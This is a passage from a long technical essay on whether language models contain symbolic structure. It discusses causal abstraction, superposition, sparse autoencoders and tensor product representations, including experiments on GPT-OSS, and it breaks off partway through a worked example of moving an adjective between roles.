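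The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. The most powerful map scored almost perfectly both before and after that point, so its score isn't evidence of what the model learned. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance, and was close to perfect only in the fully trained model. This makes the linear map look more trustworthy, and Sutter and colleagues share that intuition, but they say they can't justify it formally. They also point out that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it too may have learned some of the task.

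The most useful result for the question of rules is that interchange accuracy was low in an additional experiment where the test sentences contained none of the names from the sentences used to train the map. A variable that records who is giving should work whatever the people are called, so a map that works only for names from its training sentences has not found that variable. It has probably memorised how particular names affect the model's states.

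### Many programs in one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether simpler maps and smaller networks leave only one explanation, using networks small enough to enumerate possible explanations. In the main example, a network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. The network could do this with simpler logical operations in several ways. For example, it could check that A or B is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for "A but not B" and "B but not A" and accept either.

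The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret its units as logical operations consistent with their activations, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing two algorithms and looking for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

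As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in searches that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in searches that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are underestimates because there were too many larger circuits to check them all.

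XOR has only four possible inputs, so it isn't surprising that many explanations fit. A richer task should rule out more of them, and there is some evidence that it does. The number of explanations for a network's behaviour fell significantly as the number of logical functions it had to compute at once rose from one to four, though there was no clear change after that. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. A language model performs far more varied tasks than any of these networks, but it also has far more room for alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to language models, though they think anyone who believes the problem goes away at scale has to show why.

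Several sets of rules fit both the behaviour of these networks and the internal causes of that behaviour. Quine's problem of the Danish schoolboys therefore recurs inside the networks, even though causal tests were supposed to help with it.

This doesn't directly favour the eliminative reading, because each competing explanation is a logical formula with discrete variables, and so is a symbolic account of the network. It does weaken the claim that the network runs one particular program. An implementationalist could reply that the network implements all of them. That may be acceptable if two programs differ only in unimportant details, but it is much harder to accept if one has a variable for the subject of a sentence and another, equally successful, has none.

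Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may be fine for someone who only wants to predict or control a network, provided that they all work. They compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If two programs predict the same result for every possible intervention, no search can tell them apart. Most rival programs will differ on some interventions, though, so testing a wider variety should eliminate some of them.

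### Controls and what they cost

The most common remedy is to restrict the map, usually to linear functions. A linear map can't decode tiny differences between activations or multiply two variables together, so it can do less of the computation that researchers attribute to the network. But it may also miss information in a non-linear code, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some things non-linearly. They say researchers face a "non-linear representation dilemma", a choice between missing such information and risking a meaningless fit, and recommend deciding case by case.

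A restriction is easier to defend when it comes from the hypothesis. For example, the claim that a network uses tensor product representations implies that weighted sums can recover the fillers. If only a non-linear map can recover them, the claim is false, even if the network encodes them. But a linear restriction doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since both algorithms for adding three numbers passed with linear maps.

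Probing researchers faced the same trade-off earlier, because a powerful probe can memorise its training examples. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks*, in which each word receives a random label. The network can't represent these random labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. Researchers can compare the probe's score on the control task with its score on real labels such as "noun" and "verb". Aryaman Arora and colleagues have since applied the same idea to interventions.

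A large gap between the scores is reassuring, but nobody has established how large it needs to be. Using a weaker probe can also widen the gap while missing more of what the network represents. Other researchers proposed reporting accuracy for probes of varying complexity, or measuring how much information it takes to describe the labels with the probe's help. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate about probes was never resolved.

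Untrained networks provide another baseline. If a method finds a program in a network with random weights, then finding the same program in a trained network is no evidence that training put it there. An untrained transformer still passes information about its input from layer to layer, so a probe may recover quite a lot even though the network has learned nothing. The relevant measure is therefore how much better the method does after training. An improvement could still come from something other than symbols, since training also teaches a network which words tend to occur together. And if a map is powerful enough to score 100 per cent on the untrained network, the comparison can't show any improvement.

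Testing held-out combinations is the best of these controls for telling the three readings apart, because a rule over a variable should apply to new items. The test with unfamiliar names exposed a map that ordinary test sentences had not. McCoy and colleagues report that their formulas generalise to combinations left out of the fitting, which is hard to explain if the formulas only store pairs of words and roles.

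Failures here are ambiguous. The network may have no general variable, or it may have one that the map missed because it was fitted to too few names. Fitting the map to more names and testing it on another new set would help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers also have to decide which items are of the right type, and a network's variable might be real but cover a narrower range than they expected. For example, an edit might work for every common first name but fail for surnames.

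A mapping from states to symbols is a finding if it passes these controls and predicts the results of interventions not used to fit it. The XOR evidence suggests that more than one mapping may meet this standard, so the best searches will also include at least one rival account and an intervention for which the two predict different outputs.

### Patterns without mechanisms

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that a symbolic description can be correct even if no search finds a mechanism to match it. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a *real pattern*, one example of which is belief. We believe that the moon is not made of cheese, although most of us have never thought about it and probably nothing in our heads consistently corresponds to the belief. Saying that people have this belief still helps to predict what they will do and say.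 Futrell and Mahowald think that the structures of linguistic theory plausibly work the same way, in brains and in language models.

This view overlaps with the eliminative reading, since it allows that mechanisms may not map neatly onto rules. But Futrell and Mahowald reject the idea that the rules are only a convenient fiction. In their earlier article, *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), they advocated a "third view" and counted Smolensky's 1988 paper among its predecessors.

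The real-patterns view would be hard to place in the table of predictions, because a grammar could be a real pattern in a model's behaviour whether edits to its constituents succeed or fail. The view is therefore sensible for a linguist who wants to know whether grammar describes what a model writes, but it doesn't explain what happens inside the model.

Millière (2026) makes a related point in a commentary whose title says that language models "implement algorithms to solve linguistic tasks". He is sympathetic to the idea of real patterns, but he thinks Futrell and Mahowald understate what researchers can learn from a model's mechanisms. In his view, interventions can test in great detail which algorithms a model has learned.

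Futrell and Mahowald welcome that work but doubt that the answers will be clear-cut. They cite Sutter and colleagues in warning that an overly expressive method can find structure that isn't there. They also say that anyone looking for a circuit that implements a function clearly and exactly won't find one in a brain either, so its absence from a language model wouldn't show that the model lacks linguistic competence.

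The two sides are closer than they may sound, and which one is right could vary by task. Millière is right that we can learn more from an experiment than from the pattern of correct answers when two algorithms predict different outputs after the same swap, as with 12 and 13 in the addition example. But when dozens of programs pass every test anyone has devised, as in the XOR network, it is more accurate to say the behaviour follows a pattern than to choose one program as the mechanism. A real pattern can still turn out to have a mechanism. If edits to a single variable kept working for new words and new sentences, it would be odd to keep saying the variable existed only in the description.

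## What superposed features imply for symbols

To edit one variable in a network, a researcher has to separate it from everything else that the same numbers encode. This is hard in language models because most of their units respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this *superposition* in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and trained small networks to show how it works.

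They assume that each feature has a direction in the network's activation space, and that a state containing several features is their weighted sum:

h = Σ_i x_i w_i

Here w_i is the direction of feature *i* and x_i is how active the feature is. This assumption is the *linear representation hypothesis*. Only the step from features to the vector has to be linear; a feature such as "this clause is about music" can be a complicated function of the text. One reason to expect this format is that each layer starts by taking weighted sums, so a unit can pick out a direction in a single step. Older evidence comes from word vectors, where *king* minus *man* plus *woman* is close to *queen*.

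### Three features in two dimensions

The toy networks compress a list of features into a shorter vector and then try to restore the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b shifts the readings up or down.

Suppose that a network has two dimensions for three features: the text is in French, it mentions a bridge, and it is about music. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement puts their directions 120 degrees apart:

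- French: (1, 0)
- bridge: (−0.5, 0.87)
- music: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies the state by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the results. A direction gives 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others. With b set to zero, the readings for French, bridge and music are:

| Active features | State | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
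| French, bridge | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| French, bridge, music | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly, because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two features are active, the network identifies the right two but recovers each at only half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and leave the same state as a text with none of them.

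The damage therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is independently active half the time, 57 per cent of the texts with any active feature have more than one. That figure falls to about 5 per cent if each is active 5 per cent of the time, and to about 1 per cent if each is active 1 per cent of the time. Features that are usually inactive are called *sparse*. Many features of language are sparse; for example, very few words relate to bridges.

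Without the ReLU, storing extra features would never be worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues show that the error of such a network behaves like

L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i · w_j)²

where I is a feature's importance. The left-hand sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the right-hand sum is the cost of overlap. A purely linear network does best by keeping as many important features as it has dimensions and dropping the rest. ReLU makes negative overlap free whenever only one feature is active, which changes the balance.

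In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent it kept all five, in a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the intermediate outcome, in which some features overlap and others are missing, as partial representation. So when a search fails to find a feature, the network may not have stored it.

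*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the table of all these overlaps, WᵀW, to show that the overlaps between different features are small at low compression and become substantial at high compression.

The toy networks show how continuous numbers can carry discrete items. The network can recover which two features are active from the pair (0.5, 0.87), even though the pair doesn't look like two separate items. If features are only ever on or off, a later unit that switches on above 0.25 would also correct the half-strength readings. No such unit could recover the features when all three are active, because the information is lost. Discreteness here depends on sparse inputs and a non-linear step, and doesn't require a separate unit for each item.

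Elhage and colleagues warn that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", so the toy examples are best treated as showing what overlapping codes can do.

### Can overlapping information have separate effects?

Distributed representations don't rule out symbols, since ordinary computers use both. In the standard character code, the letter A is 1000001 and C is 1000011, so no single bit stands for a letter and each bit helps encode many letters. Superposition is a harder case because it mixes several items in the same numbers, whereas a computer keeps the letters of a word in separate memory locations.

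Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, made the best-known argument about such cases. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls it the most widely debated argument from connectionism to eliminativism. The argument is about beliefs rather than symbols, and its conclusion is that if certain network models of memory are right, there are no such things as beliefs. It is relevant to symbols because one step concerns whether pieces of information in a network can have separate effects.

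We ordinarily treat beliefs as separate states, each with its own content and effects. Ramsey and colleagues call this assumption *propositional modularity*. For example, Henry could wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator.

Their other examples concern causes. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He could infer from either fact alone that the butler is lying. We assume that he may have used either or both, and that there is usually a fact about which he used.

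Ramsey and colleagues considered networks in which one set of weights stores all the information jointly, and many of the weights contribute to many different answers. They argued that it makes no sense to ask which piece of information produced a particular answer, since all of it was involved.

The toy example shows that features superposed in a network's activations can still be separated. When French and bridge are both active, the first number in the state (0.5, 0.87) mixes the two features, with 1 coming from French and −0.5 from bridge. Subtracting French's direction, (1, 0), leaves (−0.5, 0.87), which is the state for bridge alone. If a later unit would respond to either feature, a researcher can answer the Clouseau question by removing each in turn and checking whether the unit still responds.

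Similar edits work in large models. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which Adly Templeton and colleagues found a component of a language model's activations that encoded the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening this component made the model's responses keep returning to the bridge, so a feature can have a distinctive effect without having units of its own.

The separation can be imperfect, though. If a researcher trying to remove French from the toy state subtracts too much, say 1.5 times its direction, the reading for bridge becomes 1.25 instead of the 1 that bridge alone should give. How separate two causes are depends on how much their directions overlap and how precise the edit is.

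The Golden Gate edit also changed an active feature, whereas the argument about belief concerns information that a network stores but isn't using. Strengthening the bridge feature doesn't show that anyone could make the model forget only where the bridge is. Showing that would require editing the weights and checking what else the model had forgotten. Feature-level interventions refute the general claim that joint storage rules out separate causes, but they don't show that every fact in a network's weights is separable.

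### Two kinds of distributed code

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that the word "distributed" covers two strategies with very different consequences. He calls them *composition* and *superposition*, and illustrates them with coloured shapes that he takes from a 1989 paper by Thorpe. With four colours and four shapes, there are sixteen coloured shapes to represent:

| Code | Units needed | How it represents a red circle |
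|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One unit for "red circle" |
| Compositional | 8 | A unit for "red" and a unit for "circle" |
| Maximal superposition | 4 | An arbitrary pattern, such as 1 0 1 1 |

In the compositional code, a red circle and a red square share the unit for red, so whatever a later layer learns about red things applies to both. That unit is the sort of part Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, even though the code spreads each object over several units. The local code is the least distributed of the three, but a red circle and a red square share no units in it. We therefore can't tell whether a code contains reusable parts from how distributed it is.

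A linear probe can detect "red" in the local code by adding up the four units for red objects. Olah thinks it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the code has a feature for red, since the category comes from the probe's addition.

The more features a fixed set of units holds in superposition, the less freely those features can combine. Four on-off units have sixteen possible states, which is enough for four features that occur in every combination or sixteen features that never occur together. Sixteen features that combine freely would need 65,536 states.

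A network can mix the strategies when only a few features are active at once. Sentences probably meet this condition, because a language may have 50,000 words but only one of them is the main verb of a given clause. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues tended to represent features that occurred together at right angles, and features that never occurred together in opposite directions. A language model that did the same could keep the subject and the verb separate while letting alternative verbs overlap.

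Composition doesn't solve the binding problem. A red circle next to a blue square and a blue circle next to a red square both activate the same four features: "red", "blue", "circle" and "square". A local code can tell these scenes apart, but it needs a separate unit for every combination of color and shape.

### Recovering features

In the toy examples the feature directions are known in advance. In a language model researchers have to find them, and the usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. This is a small network that they train on recorded activations of the larger one. It turns an activation vector *h* into a list of feature strengths *z*, and then tries to rebuild *h* from the list:

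z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

L = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ_i z_i

The list *z* is usually longer than *h*, which leaves room for superposed features. The columns of W_dec are the candidate directions for these features. The loss L penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the total strength of the features, so training favours reconstructions that use only a few features. Another version, the *top-k* SAE, keeps the *k* strongest features and sets the others to zero. Researchers then interpret each feature, often by looking at the texts that activate it most.

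The autoencoder's loss doesn't measure meaning or how the model uses its activations. Its sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of the active features, can also hide composition. Suppose that a model represents "red" and "circle" at right angles, each with strength 1. Listing them separately adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single "red circle" feature, pointing halfway between them, gives the same vector with a strength of only 1.41. If red circles are common and the autoencoder has a spare feature, it can lower its loss by using that feature for the combination. A researcher might then mistake the model's compositional code for a local one.

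### From a list to a structure

Even a perfect list of features is not yet a symbol structure, though a list is enough for some purposes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of one feature for Michael Jordan and another for sport, which combine into "discussion about basketball". Neither feature needs a position for this. But a list containing *cats*, *chase* and *dogs* doesn't show who is chasing whom.

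A transformer can avoid part of this problem because each token has its own vector. The vector for "cats" could contain the features "cats" and "subject", and the vector for "dogs" could contain "dogs" and "object", which would keep the pairs separate. The problem remains when a single vector has to represent the whole sentence, as the vector at the final full stop might.

One solution is for that vector to have a feature for each pairing of word and role, such as *cats*-as-subject and *cats*-as-object. This fits the linear representation hypothesis, but the earlier objection applies because 50,000 words and 20 roles would need a million such directions, compared with 50,020 if words and roles had separate vectors.

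Superposition weakens this objection because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions would have room for a million. Two random directions in it typically overlap by about 0.016, and even the closest pair among a million should overlap by only about 0.12. The interference would be manageable as long as a sentence activates just a few directions.

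The better argument is that word and role vectors are easier to learn than separate directions. A million separate directions with 4,096 numbers each require about 4.1 billion numbers. If each word instead has a vector of 256 numbers and each role has a vector of 20, the total is only about 34 million. That includes the weights that turn their products into a residual-stream vector, which the figure of 50,020 leaves out. A network with separate directions would also learn nothing about *plumber*-as-subject from sentences in which *plumber* is the object, so the two schemes predict different results when a word appears in a new role.

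### One equation behind four methods

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that tensor product representations (TPRs) underlie the success of several popular methods. They used 29,645 sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. For three language models, they took the vector at the full stop. They also studied three *embedding models*, which are trained to summarise a text as a single vector.

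They then fitted the equation for a transformed TPR, W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b, to these vectors. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 if the equation accounts for all the variation between sentences and 0 if it does no better than predicting the average vector. On new sentences, R² ranged from 0.64 to 0.74 for the language models and from 0.90 to 0.94 for the embedding models. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models fit less well because their full-stop vectors were not trained to summarise sentences.

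From the fitted equation, they constructed versions of four methods that researchers normally apply separately:

| Method | How it follows from the equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies between sentences | Subtracting sentences that differ in one word cancels everything else | As accurate as ordinary analogies, or more so |
| Linear probes | Undo W, then unbind one role | 99.7% for subjects in Qwen3-8B (trained probe: 99.9%), but 89.6% in ModernBERT (trained: 99.3%) |
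| Sparse autoencoders | One feature for each pairing of a word with a role | R² of 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Activation patching | Add the difference between two subjects' contributions | Correlation above 0.999 with ordinary patching |

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another, like the interchange interventions used to test causal abstraction. In this test, the model was given "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and had to supply *actor*. An ordinary patch from a sentence about a linguist tends to make it supply *linguist* instead. Zhang and McCoy calculated the required change from their equation, and it had almost the same effect as the ordinary patch at every layer and position. This is causal evidence, though the correlation between the two effects also covers many positions where neither patch does much.

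These results show that one equation can connect the four methods, but most of them don't support TPRs over a code with a separate direction for each pairing of a word and a role. Separate directions also add up, so the same subtractions cancel and the same patches work. The fitted equation can imitate such a code because it gives each of the 82 words a vector of at least 128 numbers, which lets W assign any direction to each pairing. The R² therefore mainly measures whether the subject, verb and object make separate contributions that add up. In the language models, 26 to 36 per cent of the variation didn't fit that description.

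The autoencoders have better reconstruction scores than the TPR equation, but their task is easier. The equation has to predict a vector from the sentence alone, while an autoencoder starts with the vector it has to rebuild. An autoencoder can also give a feature any strength, whereas the equation treats each word as either present or absent. If those strengths predicted the model's behaviour, they would be evidence for something like gradient symbols. But they might equally just be fitting variation that the equation leaves out.

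In a more informative experiment, reported in an appendix, Zhang and McCoy refitted the equation without sentences that had any of seven nouns as the subject or any of seven others as the object. They then tested it on sentences containing those missing noun-role pairings. The average R² for the embedding models was 0.95, compared with 0.97 on familiar pairings. Separate, unrelated directions for each pairing can't explain this result, because the fitted sentences would contain no information about the direction of a missing pairing. This experiment didn't include the language models, but McCoy and colleagues have run held-out tests on those.

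### Is there a fixed list of features?

If features are to serve as symbols, or as parts of them, there should be a fact about which features a network has. Elhage and colleagues found it difficult to define a feature. They wanted a definition under which *cat* and *car* are features but *cat* + *car* is only a mixture. They settled on defining features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

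Their toy networks also show how a network's unit of storage can be a mixture of features. When two of the features built into the data usually occurred together and space was short, the network stored their sum as a single feature and discarded the difference between them.

In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues argued that autoencoders don't find canonical units. Larger autoencoders found features that smaller ones had missed. When they trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first, many of those directions split into parts. "Einstein", for example, split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Zhang and McCoy also cite work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose whose title reports that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

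This is a serious problem for treating an autoencoder's list of features as the network's vocabulary of symbols, but it's less serious for symbols in general. Linguists can divide a sentence into phrases, words or parts of words, and each division supports different generalisations. The case for symbols depends on whether some level of division lets us predict the results of edits, and whether the same parts appear wherever the theory predicts them.

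Also in 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. By standard automated measures, the resulting features were about as interpretable as those from trained models. As with probes, the input alone can leave recognisable patterns in an untrained network's activations, so a feature's interpretability is no evidence that training produced it.

Some features may also need more than one direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). On a perfectly regular circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. "Three days later" is then a turn of about 154 degrees from any starting day, a pattern that seven unrelated directions would not capture.

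The circle of weekdays is evidence against an inventory in which every feature is a single direction, but not against symbols. The seven days can still be distinct items, and the same rotation works for all of them, so it behaves like a rule over a variable. A revisionist might hope to find a case like this, because the basic operation is a rotation rather than a step through a list. Fillers in a tensor product representation (TPR) are already vectors with many dimensions, so they can easily form a circle.

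Zhang and McCoy found another case that single directions describe poorly. They trained a *GRU*, an older kind of network that reads one item at a time, to reverse lists of six numbers. It reversed every test list correctly, so it must have stored the first number, yet a trained linear probe identified that number only 58.7 per cent of the time. When they replaced the network's state with one built from the TPR equation, over 99.9 per cent of the reversed lists were still correct, which shows that an equation can describe how a network builds its states even when a linear probe can't reliably decode them.

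### Computing with overlapping features

A symbol system must operate on its symbols as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can compute directly on features in superposition, without unpacking them first. Their example was the absolute value of x, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and so takes two units for each feature. When features were sparse, their networks learned to share units between features and still computed approximately correct values.

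Theoretical constructions show that a single MLP layer can compute, for each pair of *m* sparse features, whether both are present, with a small error. This takes about m^(2/3) units, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, and m^(2/3) is 100. The construction works even if the input features are themselves in superposition. With added layers that correct errors, a deep network of width *d* can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5 through many steps.

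This matters for symbols because rules have conditions like "both are present." In Smolensky and colleagues' production system, for instance, a rule applies only when several variables have particular values. Their compiled network gave each variable its own block of dimensions, but the theory indicates that separate blocks aren't necessary. Like their compiler, though, the theory shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

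### What each reading can make of it

An eliminativist can argue that interference causes behaviour that no grammar would predict. In the toy example, adding music to a French text about a bridge erases all three features. The angles between the features' directions explain this, and no rule about French, bridges or music does. In a related result, Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition developed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately harmful changes to their input, and that this vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. A language model that got agreement wrong because an unrelated feature overlapped with the one for plural would be making the sort of error eliminativists need.

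Implementationalists can adopt a different idea from the same work, that a network in superposition noisily simulates a larger one in which every feature has its own unit. The symbolic program would then describe the larger network, and interference between features would be the noise. Researchers can define this noise precisely by measuring how much the features overlap and calculating the errors the overlaps should cause. But the larger network might contain only a long list of features, so implementationalists still have to show that it binds fillers to roles and applies the same operations to all of them.

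Revisionists can accept circles and graded strengths as the symbols of a new theory. Smolensky's limitivism fits superposition particularly well because the toy example has an actual limit. As features become rarer, the proportion of texts with interference falls towards zero, and describing the state as a set of discrete features becomes arbitrarily accurate. Real texts never reach this limit, so some errors should remain unless later layers remove them.

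A network may also represent some features more exactly than others. In some of the toy networks, the most important features had dimensions to themselves while less important ones overlapped. A language model could likewise represent grammatical number almost exactly and rare facts only roughly. Researchers could test this by keeping a sentence's grammar the same and varying its content so that more features are active at once. If agreement errors rise with the measured overlap, interference is affecting the grammar; otherwise, the network either keeps grammatical features apart or removes the interference before using them.

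## Role and filler structure found in language models

To recover a structure from a network rather than just a list of features, researchers have to find fillers tied to roles. Tensor product representations (TPRs) give them a specific equation to look for. When Smolensky published the equation in 1990, he suggested that networks might learn such codes by themselves, but he thought the learning methods of the time were probably too weak.

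### Early searches

In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) began with small networks that read up to six digits, compressed them into one vector and wrote them out again. They fitted tensor-product representations to these vectors and gave the fitted versions to the decoder, the part of the network that writes the digits. For networks that read from left to right, the output was correct over 99 per cent of the time when the roles counted each digit's place from both ends. It was correct 87 per cent of the time when they counted only from the left, and 11 per cent when they counted only from the right.

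The same paper found less evidence of role structure in four models that turn real sentences into vectors. On most tests, a "bag of words" scheme, which gives every word the same role, fitted the vectors about as well as any structured scheme.

Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, studied a network that translates commands such as "jump opposite left" into actions (turn left, turn left, jump). None of the six role schemes they wrote by hand preserved more than 44 per cent of the network's outputs. They then trained a second network to assign roles from a set of 50, which preserved about 95 per cent, or 92 per cent when each word had to have a single role rather than a blend. The poor results of the hand-written schemes therefore did not show that the network lacked role and filler structure.

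### How DISCOVER works

McCoy and colleagues call their current version of this method DISCOVER. They choose the fillers and roles, then fit the equation E = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b to the network's vectors, adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to minimize the squared error. For new inputs, they replace the network's vectors with the equation's and count how often the rest of the network still produces the whole correct output.

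The choice of roles matters a great deal. For the list Q M Z C, they compared these schemes:

| Scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | first | second | third | fourth |
| From the right | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| From both ends | first of four | second of four | third of four | fourth of four |
| Neighbours | between the start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and the end |
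| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

The neighbours scheme is the idea behind the Wickelphones in Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network.

A network's vectors can easily fail to fit one of these schemes. If roles are positions counted from the left, then subtracting the vector for Q S from the vector for Q M Z and adding the vector for V S must give the vector for V M Z. Most ways of assigning vectors to lists would break that rule. Counting from both ends is less restrictive, because Q is "first of three" in one list and "first of two" in the other, so the two Qs needn't cancel.

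The simplest test used ten networks, each trained from different starting weights to reverse lists. All ten reversed every test list correctly. With roles based on positions counted from both ends, the fitted vectors preserved at least 99.98 per cent of each network's outputs. Positions counted only from the right worked nearly as well, but those counted only from the left worked badly, as one might expect for a task that starts with the last letter.

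McCoy and colleagues repeated this with copying and "interleaving", which takes letters alternately from the two ends of the list, so Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. They used four kinds of network, including transformers. Counting from both ends preserved an average of at least 97 per cent of the outputs for every combination of network and task.

Having more roles, and so more numbers to adjust, does not guarantee that a scheme fits better. The neighbours scheme has 729 roles, compared with 21 for counting from both ends, but it did worse every time. Another check used networks trained to put lists in alphabetical order, a task for which the original order is irrelevant. The bag of words, which had failed on the other tasks, fitted these networks reasonably well. So the method does not find ordered structure in every network.

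### Sentences stored at a full stop

A language model has no special vector for a whole sentence, so McCoy and colleagues examined the vector at the final full stop, the earliest point at which the model has processed all of it. They studied seven models, including Llama-3.1-8b, Gemma-3-27b and GPT-2-XL.

They first checked that the full stop's vector encodes the sentence. For each model, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild the preceding text from that vector alone. The decoders made no mistakes on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". They typically reproduced more than 85 per cent of the word lists and more than half of the complex sentences word for word.

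Next, they replaced the vectors with fitted ones. For the simple sentences, three roles (subject, verb and object) gave perfect results. For the complex sentences, they compared roles based on word position, counted from both ends of the sentence, with syntactic roles such as "adjective of the subject of the main clause". The position-based roles performed much better in every model.

This result surprised the researchers because earlier probes had found a lot of syntax in language models. It might have come from the decoders' training, which taught them to write words in order. The researchers therefore trained new decoders to write out the sentence's syntax tree, but word order still fitted best. The model's representation at the full stop therefore seems to store the sentence mainly as a sequence, from which a decoder can work out the tree.

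These results count against the idea that the representation at the full stop is a tree, but not against fillers and roles. The decoders often did better with the fitted vectors than with the language models' own vectors, which McCoy and colleagues consider evidence for limitivism. Because the experiment used newly trained decoders, it shows what information the vectors contain but not whether the language models use it.

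### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

To fill that gap, McCoy and colleagues had a language model answer questions using fitted vectors in place of its own. They chose GPT-OSS-20b, a model from OpenAI with publicly available weights, and six tasks. These are simplified examples:

| Task | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are agents. |
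| Running code | A function that adds Q to the front of a list, applied to S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The spy helped the poet. | The spy helps the poet. |
| Questions | The spy would help the poet. | Would the spy help the poet? |

The researchers replaced the vectors for every token of the problem in all of the model's layers. They kept the original vectors only for the instructions and worked examples, which are the same in every prompt. GPT-OSS then wrote its answer from the substitute vectors.

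In the best role scheme, each token's vector is assumed to encode that token and all earlier tokens in the problem. A role has two parts, the position of the encoded word and the position of the token whose vector contains it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" would contain three pairs of words and roles: "the" as the subject's article, "spy" as the subject noun and "helped" as the verb. Each role would also include the verb's position, since the vector is the one at "helped".

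With this scheme, accuracy stayed very close to GPT-OSS's own on all six tasks. The largest average drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each token encodes only itself did worse, so the vectors seem to combine several pairs. On the three language tasks, syntactic roles did slightly better than roles based on word order, the reverse of the result at the full stop.

Even with matching accuracy, the fitted vectors could in principle lead to different mistakes from the model's, because the measure counts correct answers and GPT-OSS got only 76 per cent of the syllogisms right. An eliminativist would want to know about any such differences.

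The equation DISCOVER found describes how GPT-OSS encodes the problem, but not the steps of the solution. It adds a separate contribution for each token, so it has no term for an intermediate result such as −6 × 3, which depends on two numbers at once. GPT-OSS still gave nearly as many correct answers, so the product doesn't have to be stored in these vectors, presumably because the model can do the multiplication while writing the answer.

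### Moving an adjective

A fitted equation also predicts what should happen when a researcher changes one part of a vector. Suppose that GPT-OSS has to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. To make it respond as if the economists were the polite ones, McCoy and colleagues subtract *polite* as the object's adjective and add *polite* as the subject's adjective. At the full stop, for example, the edit is:

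h_new = h − W(f_polite ⊗ r_object) + W(f_polite ⊗ r_subject)

Here r_object and r_subject are the roles for the two adjective positions, as seen from the full stop. To use invented numbers, let *polite* be (2, 1), r_object be (1, 0) and r_subject be (0, 1). The change to the grid, before W mixes it, is then:

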